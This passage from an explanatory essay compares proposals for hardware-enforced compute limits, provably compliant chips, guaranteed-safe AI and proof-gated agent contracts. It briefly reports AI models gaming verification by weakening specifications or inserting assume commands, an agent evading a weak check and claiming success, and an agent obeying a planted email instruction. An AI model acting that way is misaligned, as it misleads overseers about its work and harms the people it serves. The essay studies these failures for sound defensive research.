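A developer can also use receipts to show that no run in a data centre exceeded the limit. It submits receipts for all the workloads there and shows that together they account for the data centre's full capacity. The guarantee processors must also certify that the chips were idle for the rest of the time, since otherwise the developer could report a prohibited run as time when the chips were switched off.

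### Evaluations and location

Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Petrie and colleagues also want the devices to certify tests of the finished model. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that outsiders who lack access to sensitive information cannot be confident that a test result came from the model it is attributed to, or that the developer hasn't changed the model since. A guarantee processor could sign a statement connecting the result to a particular model. It could also hide the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to answer them.

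A device can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known location sends it a message and measures the time until the answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within ten milliseconds means the device is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to reveal less about the device's position, but cannot make the device seem closer than it is. This location check requires only a secure identity key, so manufacturers could offer it long before the rest of the design is ready.

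### From voluntary reports to enforced rules

Petrie and colleagues describe several ways to use the same hardware. These ways differ in who decides and what happens to a run that would break a rule. The table shows how each would apply to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens to a larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The owner decides what to report, although a government may demand reports | It goes ahead, but the owner can't obtain a certificate of compliance |
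| Binding commitment | The owner accepts the limit for a fixed period | The owner's devices block it until the period ends |
| Discretionary licence | An authority approves particular devices or runs | It goes ahead only with a licence |
| Enforced ruleset | Whoever controls the rules sets the same limit for everyone | Every device under the ruleset blocks it |

Binding commitments let rivals restrict themselves without giving a common authority power over their chips. But neither side wants to commit first, and a device cannot easily check a commitment that depends on those of another country's devices. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the sides take turns, each committing a small share of its devices at a time. The two sides could also renew their commitments well before they expire, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

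A licence gives the authority much more control over individual owners. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner can block an incoming order to stop but can't forge a renewal. The authority can refuse a licence because of something the chip could never detect, such as a failed audit, but it could also refuse one for political reasons. To limit this power, governments could agree on a list of workloads that need no licence, such as running a popular model with its safeguards in place. The risk is that users might discover the model's dangers only after the approval had become permanent.

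### Updating the rules

The 2025 reports keep the earlier requirement that *k* of *n* parties approve an update. Petrie and Aarne set out the check as a short program, which hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from unauthorised parties, counts at most one valid signature from each remaining party, and accepts the update when the count reaches *k*. The parties could require a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a number, such as the FLOP limit, within an agreed range.

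The printed program checks only the signatures, so it would also accept an old firmware version that once had enough of them, even if later versions had fixed a security flaw. To address this, Petrie and Aarne elsewhere require rollback protection, which makes a device reject firmware older than the version it already has.

For verification, owners can install updates whenever they like, because each certificate specifies which version of the rules it uses and a verifier can reject certificates based on old versions. Enforcement requires more pressure to update, so Petrie and Aarne would have each operating licence specify the oldest version that may still run. The device needs a secure clock to determine when the licence has expired. If it counts operating time instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save up licensed time to use under the old rules.

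### Prototypes and measurements

Engineers have built versions of some of the parts of a flexHEG, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules" in June 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, but they give no results from it. Petrie and colleagues also point to a prototype from OpenMined that used existing secure hardware to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner.

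*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a small working system for one of the basic measurements, the amount of computation used to train a language model. The system runs on a computer far less powerful than a data-centre accelerator, and estimates this amount from the processor's power use and utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. The verifier doesn't need to see the developer's code or data. The system extends a method from the research organisation Epoch AI that multiplies the number of accelerators by their speed, the length of the run and the expected utilisation.

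In a calculation like this, any error in the utilisation carries over to the total. If 10,000 H100s run for 146 days at an assumed 40 per cent of their peak eight-bit speed, the estimate is about 10²⁶ operations. If the true utilisation was 50 per cent, the total was 1.25 × 10²⁶. Live readings should be better than a guess, but a demonstration on one small board does not show whether they are accurate enough for a large cluster, particularly if its owner is trying to distort them.

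*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes moving the monitoring from the chips to the edge of the data centre, to avoid needing a guarantee processor that both sides must trust. A device there would hash the data that enters or leaves. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the owner would store the data. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash, and a separate secure facility would repeat the computation to check whether the declared workload accounts for the traffic.

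The two sides do not have to trust each other's electronics. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, lets the owner see everything the verifier receives. Some fields in network messages need random values, and whoever chose those values could hide a message in them. Both sides therefore commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

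This approach aims to keep the results of an undeclared workload from leaving the building, but it does not directly stop a developer from running one. It therefore also requires physical surveillance to rule out hidden connections. Checking results by repeating the computation is difficult too, because AI software can give slightly different results from the same inputs, and someone might hide information in the differences. The owner must also store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires.

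Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They do not say how to judge whether a declared workload follows the rules, so a verifier would still need one of the checking methods from the flexHEG reports. The verifier could run that method in the separate facility, which would have much more computing power than a guarantee processor.

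## One training run under each of the four proposals

The four proposals would treat the same developer differently. Suppose several governments have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rival states might adopt such a limit temporarily, to assure one another that none is building models more capable than existing ones.

A company plans to stay just below the limit, at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It will run one million training steps of 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each on 10,000 H100s, which takes about 139 days at 40 per cent of their peak eight-bit speed. It wants to sell the model first as a tool that translates old C programs into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, and later as a general chatbot.

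After the run, the company is tempted to add another 100,000 steps. These would use only 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but would bring the total to 1.045 × 10²⁶, over the limit.

### Provable contracts

The company has to submit the training program with a proof that it stays within the limit, and the run does not start if the proof is invalid. As in the proof for the matrix program, a counter tracks the total: after *k* steps it is at *k* × 9.5 × 10¹⁹, and the loop ends at one million steps. Each accelerator performs only 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the proof must cover the program for the whole cluster, and the accelerators must confirm that no others have joined. Tegmark and Omohundro propose networks of provable contracts, mainly to detect and survive intrusion, and a shared limit would need a similar network.

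Anyone can count the steps without knowing what the network will learn. But Tegmark and Omohundro want stricter specifications where the risk is greater, so a run this large might also have to meet requirements on the resulting model. The company would then face the problem McCluskey raised, that nobody can prove anything about a network before it is trained.

Selling the model is harder still, because the company would have to turn what the network has learned about translation into a conventional program and prove that program correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's less demanding option requires a proof for each action the AI recommends, so the model would have to prove that each Rust program does the same thing as the C program it replaces.

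The extra 100,000 steps form a new program that uses less than a tenth of the limit, and the company can easily prove this. An accelerator that checked only the program and its proof would run it. To prevent this, the contract must also count the computation that produced the starting weights (the numbers a network learns in training). That amount cannot be proved from the new program's text, but it could come from a signed record, since Tegmark and Omohundro allow contracts to check signatures. The limit would then depend on a measurement as well as a proof.

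### Guaranteed-safe AI

Nobody has to check the training run. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach is agnostic about how the AI was produced. Under their formal definition, two models that always choose the same actions get the same safety score in the same world model, even if one took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the other 10²⁷. The extra steps matter only because they produce a new policy, which needs a new guarantee. To enforce the limit, the governments would need a separate system, such as the AI data-centre manager that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

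The main check comes at deployment, and it suits the translation tool well. Dalrymple and colleagues give translating C into Rust as an example. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The company can keep its neural network, because the verifier can examine each translation instead of the network. If a translation fails the check, the customer never receives it, and the model can try again.

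Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "the same" is hard to define when the two programs have very different structures. But once someone has written a good specification, the company can reuse it for its next model, so later checks take less work.

### The original flexHEG

The company submits a compute graph without a proof. The guarantee processors add up the operations in the graph, find that the total is under the limit, and let the run begin. They also keep a signed count of the computation behind each result. When the company adds its extra steps, the chips carry out the first 52,631 and block the next one. A developer who opens a chip to get around the block destroys the chip.

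This handles the extension better than a proof about the new program alone, if the company cannot pass off its saved weights as ordinary data.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists two further rules that might apply. One would require large training runs to include standard tests of the model in their compute graphs. Before the run, the graph can show that the tests will take place, but not how the model will score. Petrie and colleagues later described a version in which the chips stop training if the score passes a threshold.

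The other rule would require the company to encrypt the finished weights so that only flexHEG chips could use them. The chips could then enforce particular safeguards whenever the translation tool runs. They would confirm that the safeguards were in place, but not that the translations were correct.

### The 2025 design

If the chips only verify claims, the company can start the run without anyone's approval. The guarantee processors count the operations during the run, and afterwards the company can obtain a certificate that training the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

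A device may perform more operations after it has sent the count, while it is still sending the result. Petrie and Aarne therefore add an allowance to the count and stop the transmission if the device exceeds it. Even if the allowance for each of the 10,000 chips covered a full minute at peak speed, the total would rise by only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.001 per cent of the limit. Errors in the counters matter far more, because the company has left a margin of only 5 per cent.

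The chips would also run all 100,000 extra steps. The company could not get a certificate for the extended model, but it could still show the one for the earlier version. A government would have to require a certificate for the model in use.

The certificate is still much better evidence than the company's word. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 20 per cent of its computing power for training and the rest for serving customers, but actually uses all of it for one training run. If the company's reported 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP were only a fifth of the total, the model would have taken 4.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

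When the translation tool goes on sale, the guarantee processors can certify which devices have received the weights and which safeguards are running. Some questions are too vague for a chip to check, such as whether the model is "safe". For these questions, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a government's representative could examine the detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they could remember.

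The company might instead export the weights unencrypted, but the chips could then no longer track what happened to them. Someone could train the model further or combine it with others. Petrie and colleagues think this would probably add no more capability than a tenfold increase in computation, and they suggest setting export thresholds conservatively. By that reasoning, if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the export threshold would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and this model would have to stay on flexHEG chips.

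### The proposals side by side

| | Provable contracts (2023) | Guaranteed-safe AI (2024) | Original flexHEG (2024) | Revised flexHEG (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object checked | Each program | The deployed system's effects in a world model | Each workload and the computation behind its results | Whatever the owner wants, or has, to show |
| Evidence accepted | A formal proof from the developer; signatures for some contracts | A proof, a bound on probability or an estimate of one | The chip's own analysis and counts | Signed measurements, sometimes with logs for auditors |
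| Strength of the claim | Certain, if the hardware matches its description | A limit on the probability of harm, if the world model is accurate | Nobody can break the rule on a working chip, if the checks and the casing hold | As reliable as the measurements and the signing keys |
| Author of the rules | Society, with meta-contracts to control changes | Ideally, the public through collective deliberation | Several governments, by vote | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states |
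| What people must still trust | The specification, the proof checker and the hardware | The specification, the world model, the verifier and whoever deploys the AI | The checking software, the update process and the tamper response | The measurements, the keys and the casing, as well as whoever responds to violations |
| Automatic refusal | Yes, before the program starts | Yes for outputs that must pass a verifier; no for training | Yes, before or during the run | Only if someone configures the chip to enforce a rule |

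### How "guarantee" changed its meaning

Only the 2023 proposal requires a proof from the developer before any workload can run. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a provably compliant GPU "should be unable to run anything but" proof-carrying code that meets its specifications. But they define provably compliant hardware more loosely, as hardware governed by a provable contract, and such a contract may check signatures instead of proofs. A GPU that ran any program signed by a regulator could therefore meet the definition without being limited to proof-carrying code.

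In 2023, a guarantee meant that a violation was provably impossible. In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues broadened the term to include limits on the probability of a violation, and estimates of those limits. The flexHEG memo of that August instead used "compliance guarantees" to mean assurance that nobody has the technical means to break a rule. That assurance depends mainly on a chip that nobody can bypass, and the check may be as simple as adding up operations.

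By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were writing about guarantees for past as well as future workloads. For a past workload, a guarantee means a trustworthy report, since it is too late to prevent anything. Petrie and colleagues list verification, rules, binding commitments and licences as categories of guarantee.

The kinds of error changed too. A proof checker whose logic and description of the machine are sound can err only by rejecting a program that obeys the rule, but a chip that relies on measurement can also accept one that breaks it. A certificate from a 2025 flexHEG therefore means little unless we know roughly how often the device is wrong and how easily someone could fool it.

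The flexHEG proposals still use formal proof, chiefly to secure the software that does the checking. Dalrymple relied on it heavily in his February 2025 talk, but it is much less prominent in the April reports. Petrie and Aarne's development plan for the guarantee processor includes an open design, trial attacks and outside audits, but no formal proof that the processor works as intended.

### What each change gains and loses

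With guaranteed-safe AI, the company can keep its neural network and make a claim about what the translations will do, but it can't be certain of that claim. The governments also lose their control over training.

The original flexHEG restores that control and doesn't require the company to prove anything. Its count also carries over with the model from one run to the next. But this design can establish much less about the finished model, which may still be dangerous even if it stays under the limit.

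Mistakes do less harm under the 2025 design. If the counters read 10 per cent too high, chips that enforced the limit would stop this legal run on about day 133 of 139. Chips that only verify would let it finish but withhold the certificate, and the company could then open its logs to an auditor. Owners also keep control of their chips, which may make governments more willing to install them, but governments then can't use the chips to stop an illegal run.

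### Combining the proposals

Several parts of the four proposals could be combined. For the training run, the company could supply a proof of the number of operations, and the guarantee processors could also count them. Checking the proof would catch an oversized program before it ran, while the count would catch the extra 100,000 steps and could reveal an accelerator running something other than the approved program. A guarantee processor could run the proof checker itself, although a long proof might take a while to check.

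At deployment, the chips could decrypt the weights only for a system in which a verifier approves each translation. Petrie and colleagues call this general arrangement controlled deployment, and one of the required safeguards could be a gatekeeper of the kind ARIA wanted. Nobody could then use this model without the gatekeeper, but people could still run an equally capable model on ordinary chips.

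Formal proof could also make the flexHEG itself more trustworthy. Petrie and Aarne's short program for approving updates would be a good place to start. An attempt to prove that the program never accepts an older version of the rules would fail, which would reveal the need for rollback protection.

These combinations work for the translation tool because people can define a correct translation fairly precisely. They would help much less with the chatbot. The chips could confirm how much computation went into it and which safeguards were running, but a verifier could not check its answers without a definition of harmful advice.

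## Can the dangerous properties be specified and proved?

Harmful advice has no definition, and this problem extends beyond the chatbot. Critics of the 2023 proposal doubt that anyone can write formal specifications for the dangers that matter most. They also doubt that anyone could prove such a property of a large neural network, or translate the network into code simple enough to reason about.

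### Viruses, terrorists and dogs

McCluskey's 2023 review found the plan plausible, mainly because AI was quickly getting better at finding proofs. He still suspected that leading AI systems are too complex to prove anything about, but admitted he had no strong argument for this. He suggested starting with a narrower property than harmlessness, namely that an AI will not interfere with a person who presses a button to shut it down. Even this is hard to formalise. Cutting the wire to the button is clearly interference, but talking the person out of pressing it might be too.

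Some readers who replied to the review thought specification was a much bigger obstacle than McCluskey had suggested. One discussed his example of a basic property, that an AI should refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. A formal version would have to define "virus", "terrorist" and "help" in terms of the AI's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to do that for any of them.

The same reader proposed the easier test of defining a picture of a dog. The specification would be a formula that takes the roughly 3.1 million numbers in a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel colour image and gives the probability that the image shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network on labelled pictures and use the function it learns. But then the specification is itself an inscrutable network, and proving that another network agrees with it doesn't establish whether either can recognise a dog.

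Another reader asked who would write the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write them with AI's help. If an AI turns "nobody can fly this plane into a building" into a very long mathematical specification, the proof checker can confirm that the flight software meets it, but people still can't tell whether the specification means what they asked for.

Omohundro replied that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. His examples were that programs should not read memory that does not belong to them, leak private data or loop forever, and that robots and planes should not crash into things. For biological laboratories, he proposed starting with machine-checkable versions of the safety rules people already follow. He agreed that choosing the rules was "not at all trivial" and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

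This is a good answer for rules about a particular machine. For example, a laboratory freezer can require two valid keys without any definition of a terrorist. The answer is less convincing for rules that rely on the judgement of the person following them, as safety rules written for people often do.

JM, a blogger who calls the proposal "probably our best hope", thinks it will fail anyway because of the specification problem. JM is less worried about predicting the consequences of an AI's actions, because the rules could leave a wide margin for error. But JM doubts that anyone can specify an acceptable AI, which would have to be visibly safe to everybody and let people make their own mistakes but not terrible ones. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues said they revised the original flexHEG because many safety properties lacked a definition that a chip could check.

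### Starting with cybersecurity

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed starting with problems that are easier than "don't drive humanity extinct" and worth solving anyway: keeping intruders out of computers, securing blockchains, protecting private messages and defending critical infrastructure. Solving each would make it harder for a hostile AI or its user to cause harm, and the work would improve the tools for harder specifications.

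One of their own examples shows how easily a simple specification can miss the danger. They write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have validly proved that the lock opened only for the correct code, but the specification would also have needed to rule out a code that someone could guess.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a built-in proof system. The proofs ruled out whole classes of error, including memory errors, but some defects survived. One program for encoding data in post-quantum cryptography worked for only one of the possible parameter settings. A routine for deriving keys passed every required proof despite a transposition error. An agent also got around a weak check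 and reported success.

This result helps the supporters because it shows that AI can already produce some kinds of verified security software. It also shows that cybersecurity specifications are harder than they look. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It similarly holds that verification can secure many vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk.

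For AI chips, the more serious limitation is that a harmful program can satisfy all of these rules. A program that designs toxins can stay within its own memory, keep its data private and finish on time. Verified software would stop it from breaking into a laboratory's computer, but it could still give its design to someone with access to a laboratory.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

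Several mathematicians and computer scientists have published a different objection, that no system of checks can certify every safe program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads an AI's program and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper applies a simple, exact rule that the program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls "opening the safe".

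He gives the example of a program that tests the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Under Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The gatekeeper could watch it run for a million steps without seeing a violation, but would have to prove the conjecture to certify that the program is safe.

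Pérez-Acle proves that no set of finitely checkable certificates can cover every safe program without also covering an unsafe one. The gatekeeper can still catch every violation of the safety rule by waiting for it to occur. For two other rules, nobody can reliably confirm either compliance or violation: a program's public output must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request. More elaborate rulebooks do not solve the problem, since any sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to certify some compliant program of about *n* bits.

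A time limit makes all these rules checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But any checker that is always right must run for almost the whole time limit on some programs. Without the supplier's help, a chip enforcing a cap on operations might therefore have to do most of the computation to determine whether the program stays under the cap. The loop invariant in the matrix example avoids this work because the supplier has arranged the program to make the number of operations predictable.

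*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that a checker could in principle determine whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case the check would take impractically long. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in a program, and more computing power does not remove it.

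A proof-gated chip can reject the Goldbach program, so these theorems don't refute Omohundro's earlier reply about systems designed for easy verification. Pérez-Acle's last theorem supports Omohundro, because it shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle came from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper and was not typical of the rest. The theorems do count against the claim that provable safety is the only path, since they show that some safe programs have no proof of safety. They don't address how much useful AI work a strict chip would have to reject.

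### How good AI has become at finding proofs

The 82.6 per cent that Tegmark and Omohundro cited for Meta's prover comes from *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). It is the share the system proved of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, rather than a share of all Metamath's theorems. People had already proved every theorem in that set, whereas a supplier who needs a proof about a new program can't be sure that one exists. On miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, the same system proved 58.6 per cent of the validation set in the Lean language.

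Provers have improved, as forecast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Seed-Prover system had reached 99.6 per cent on the miniF2F benchmark by August 2025. With a companion program for geometry, it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI has had more difficulty with proofs about programs than with competition mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark, tested AI on "vericoding", in which it receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the smallest digit first. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the two inputs. Given 3, written 1,1, and 5, written 1,0,1, the program must return a list with the value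 8, such as 0,0,0,1. The AI has to find a method of carrying digits and prove that the method works for lists of any length.

Nine general-purpose models worked on over 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. They usually had five attempts at each task and could read the checker's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, which searches for much of the proof automatically | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
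| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean, in which the model must write the proof in more detail | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the higher figures, but these combine the results of nine models. On the 62 tasks about arithmetic with long binary numbers, even the combined score was only 48 per cent in Dafny, 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Verus. Most tasks in the benchmark take fewer than 100 lines to solve, and the models failed more often as their solutions got longer.

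Progress has nevertheless been fast. In an older test, where the program already exists and the AI only has to finish the proof in Dafny, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model a little over a year later. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent, run within a program that managed the verification, proved all 217 lemmas it attempted from RustBelt, a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. These proofs concern programs whose simultaneous tasks share memory, and they are among the hardest in software verification. The agent had no help from an expert in Coq, the proof system it used.

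Researchers have also begun to test verification on larger and more ordinary programs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies formal specifications and proofs for 500 coding tasks from real projects. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories, and counts a repository as solved only if every specification has a proof. A proof may be missing because the agent could not find one or because the program is wrong.

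Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the search for proofs, and that expectation looks much better supported in 2026 than it did in 2023. The evidence is strongest where experts have already written the definitions and stated exactly what needs proving.

### Proving the wrong thing

Writing a specification is a separate skill from proving that a program meets it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. To exclude that program, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

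Such gaps can make a proof easier, so an AI has an incentive to look for them, and Bursuc and colleagues found models doing so. Some tried to replace the required condition with "true", which any program satisfies, or inserted a command that makes the checker assume what it should prove. Both tricks leave visible traces in the code, so automatic checks can block them, but a specification that was too weak from the start leaves no such trace.

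Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them established something other than what the task's original author had intended. The sample was small, with five solutions for each language and source of tasks, and many of the specifications were AI translations. Still, these were short textbook problems with clear right answers, whereas specifying "harmless" is a longer problem without one.

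*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean that scores programs, specifications and proofs separately. It reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 72.6 per cent of the programs right, 52.3 per cent of the specifications and only 4.9 per cent of the proofs. Proof was the main obstacle for that model, which matches what Tegmark and Omohundro said in 2023. The RustBelt result suggests that this obstacle is shrinking. Errors in specifications are harder to eliminate by the same means, because a proof checker gives the AI an exact signal when a proof fails but none when a specification doesn't capture the intended property.

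*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on AI agents, concludes that specification is a real bottleneck and that researchers have paid too little attention to it. When AI systems translate ordinary language into formulas, the grammar is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong. Verification based on such formulas could give people false confidence.

Supporters have been largely right about proofs, and critics about specifications. Proofs that are easy to produce make every good specification more valuable, including a limit on the operations in a training run, but they do not help anyone define harmful advice.

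### What people have proved about trained networks

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks without first turning the networks into ordinary code. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, and a program can check the property exactly. The difficulty is the number of cases, because a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that output zero.

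Good methods rule out most combinations without examining them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size, 300 units each, from an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network will not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers could write this down without defining an aircraft in terms of pixels, because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

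For pictures, researchers usually prove something much weaker, that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer. This avoids having to define a dog, since a person has already labelled the image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained such guarantees for a large image classifier by averaging its answers over many randomly altered copies of each picture. The guarantees hold with high probability and covered 49 per cent of test images. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest permitted change would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

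Tegmark and Omohundro favoured having researchers work out how a network functions and use that knowledge in a proof. This approach has succeeded on toy examples. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, which fits the 2023 argument. JM thinks examining the network's insides is unnecessary, because an AI could be asked to write down its algorithms and proofs, just as Newton wrote down his law of gravitation without anyone examining his brain.

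None of this comes close to proving that a frontier language model is harmless. Such a model has billions of parameters, its inputs and outputs are text, and nobody has an equivalent of the aircraft property for text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) said that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It was more hopeful about verifying the code that AI writes and the software that contains it.

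### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a framework for containing an AI with verified software. It applies Necula's scheme to AI agents, which act by calling tools such as an email program or a payment service. Before each call, the agent must supply a proof that the call will keep to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is valid.

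In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may be working for the agency's benefit. The contract says that at every moment:

- the total committed, including fees, must be at most 2,000 euros;
- the passport may go only to the consulate;
- every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

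Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros for the first night and 700 for the second, and asks to book a third night for up to 450. The Airlock works out that, to meet the budget, the agent must prove that 900 + 700 + 450 is at most 2,000. The total is 2,050, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not happen. The agent can look for a room at 400 or less. The contract needs no separate limit on each booking, because the agent can divide the money as it likes.

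It is important that the Airlock forms the statement itself. The agent cannot replace it with "true", as some models tried to do in the vericoding tests. In general, the agent does not see everything. Let *v* be what it can see, C the contract's conditions, and D(*s*, *s*′) the relation that holds if the call might take the system from state *s* to state *s*′. The agent must prove that

for all *s* and *s*′, if View(*s*) = *v*, C(*s*) and D(*s*, *s*′), then C(*s*′).

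The agent must show that the contract holds both during and after the call, whatever the hidden facts are and whatever the tool does. It must also show that the tool's description covers the call, because a call with no described effects would otherwise pass without any guarantee. Finding a proof takes time, so the proof must also allow for changes that occur before the call runs.

The agent writes its proofs in Lean, or asks another program to write them. In the example, it first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the call fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again, and gets the same recorded 5. Later it reads an email with a planted instruction to send the passport to a fake visa office, and tries to obey. The Airlock blocks this too because the address is not the consulate's, so it doesn't need to detect the trick. Once the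 agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, it can prove the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the agent's fee of 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from start to finish for any agent, however malicious, and for any sequence of requests. They have published the formal definitions and proofs in Lean. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as described, and that the Airlock's own routine for starting and supervising the contract keeps to the conditions. They also assume that the tool descriptions include everything the tools can do and that the agent has no other way to affect the system.

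For the theorem to protect the parties in practice, the Airlock's records must also be accurate, and the contract must correctly state what the parties need. If a hotel adds a 50-euro charge that the payment tool's description omits, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is valid. Guaranteed-safe AI, which Ciliberto and colleagues say they are developing for tool use, has the same weakness when its world model is inaccurate. The problem is easier to manage for these contracts because a payment service is much simpler to describe than a power grid or a society, and several contracts can reuse the description. The parties can also agree in advance who pays if a description is wrong.

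The example also shows a limit of formal specification. No formula defines a hotel that suits a family, so the parties choose an AI model with a fixed prompt and agree to treat its rating as the truth. This is the dog problem again, with a network serving as the definition. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. They also note that a contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match. They propose AI assistants that would draft contracts and show the parties unwanted trips that the draft allows, but they leave testing this idea to future work.

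They have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much useful work the agents complete. Those figures would be useful because *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to finish its task safely.

Proof-Carrying Contracts is a good test of Omohundro's 2025 version of provable contracts, in which an untrusted AI must justify each action, but it does not test a chip that refuses uncertified workloads. The Airlock never examines the agent's model, so it works the same way whether training took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and the model can run on any accelerator. The contract protects only what the parties put behind the Airlock, such as the passport and the money. It does not restrict anyone who runs the same model elsewhere.

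The budget rule would carry over to chips quite easily, though. If starting a training job were a tool call, the contract could limit total computation to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer would have to prove that the computation already used plus the most the new job could use stayed below the limit. This check would have caught the 100,000 extra steps in the earlier example. But the Airlock would have to control every route to the accelerators, even against their owner, who could open the machines and rewire them.

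## Do proofs hold for physical hardware under attack?

If an owner opens an accelerator and rewires it, any theorem about the original design remains true but no longer describes the chip. Proof-gated compute therefore needs some assurance that the chip in the data centre matches the design in the proof, and that it will keep matching while a determined opponent tries to change it.

### Proof and physical law

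Omohundro holds that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only absolute guarantees, and he wants secure hardware to rest on both. Tegmark made the same appeal in a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*. By "provable" he meant that harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics", not that a judge could be persuaded.

This requires a formal description of the physical world, and Omohundro thinks the foundation for one already exists. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so an attacker with a drill or a laser works far below that limit.

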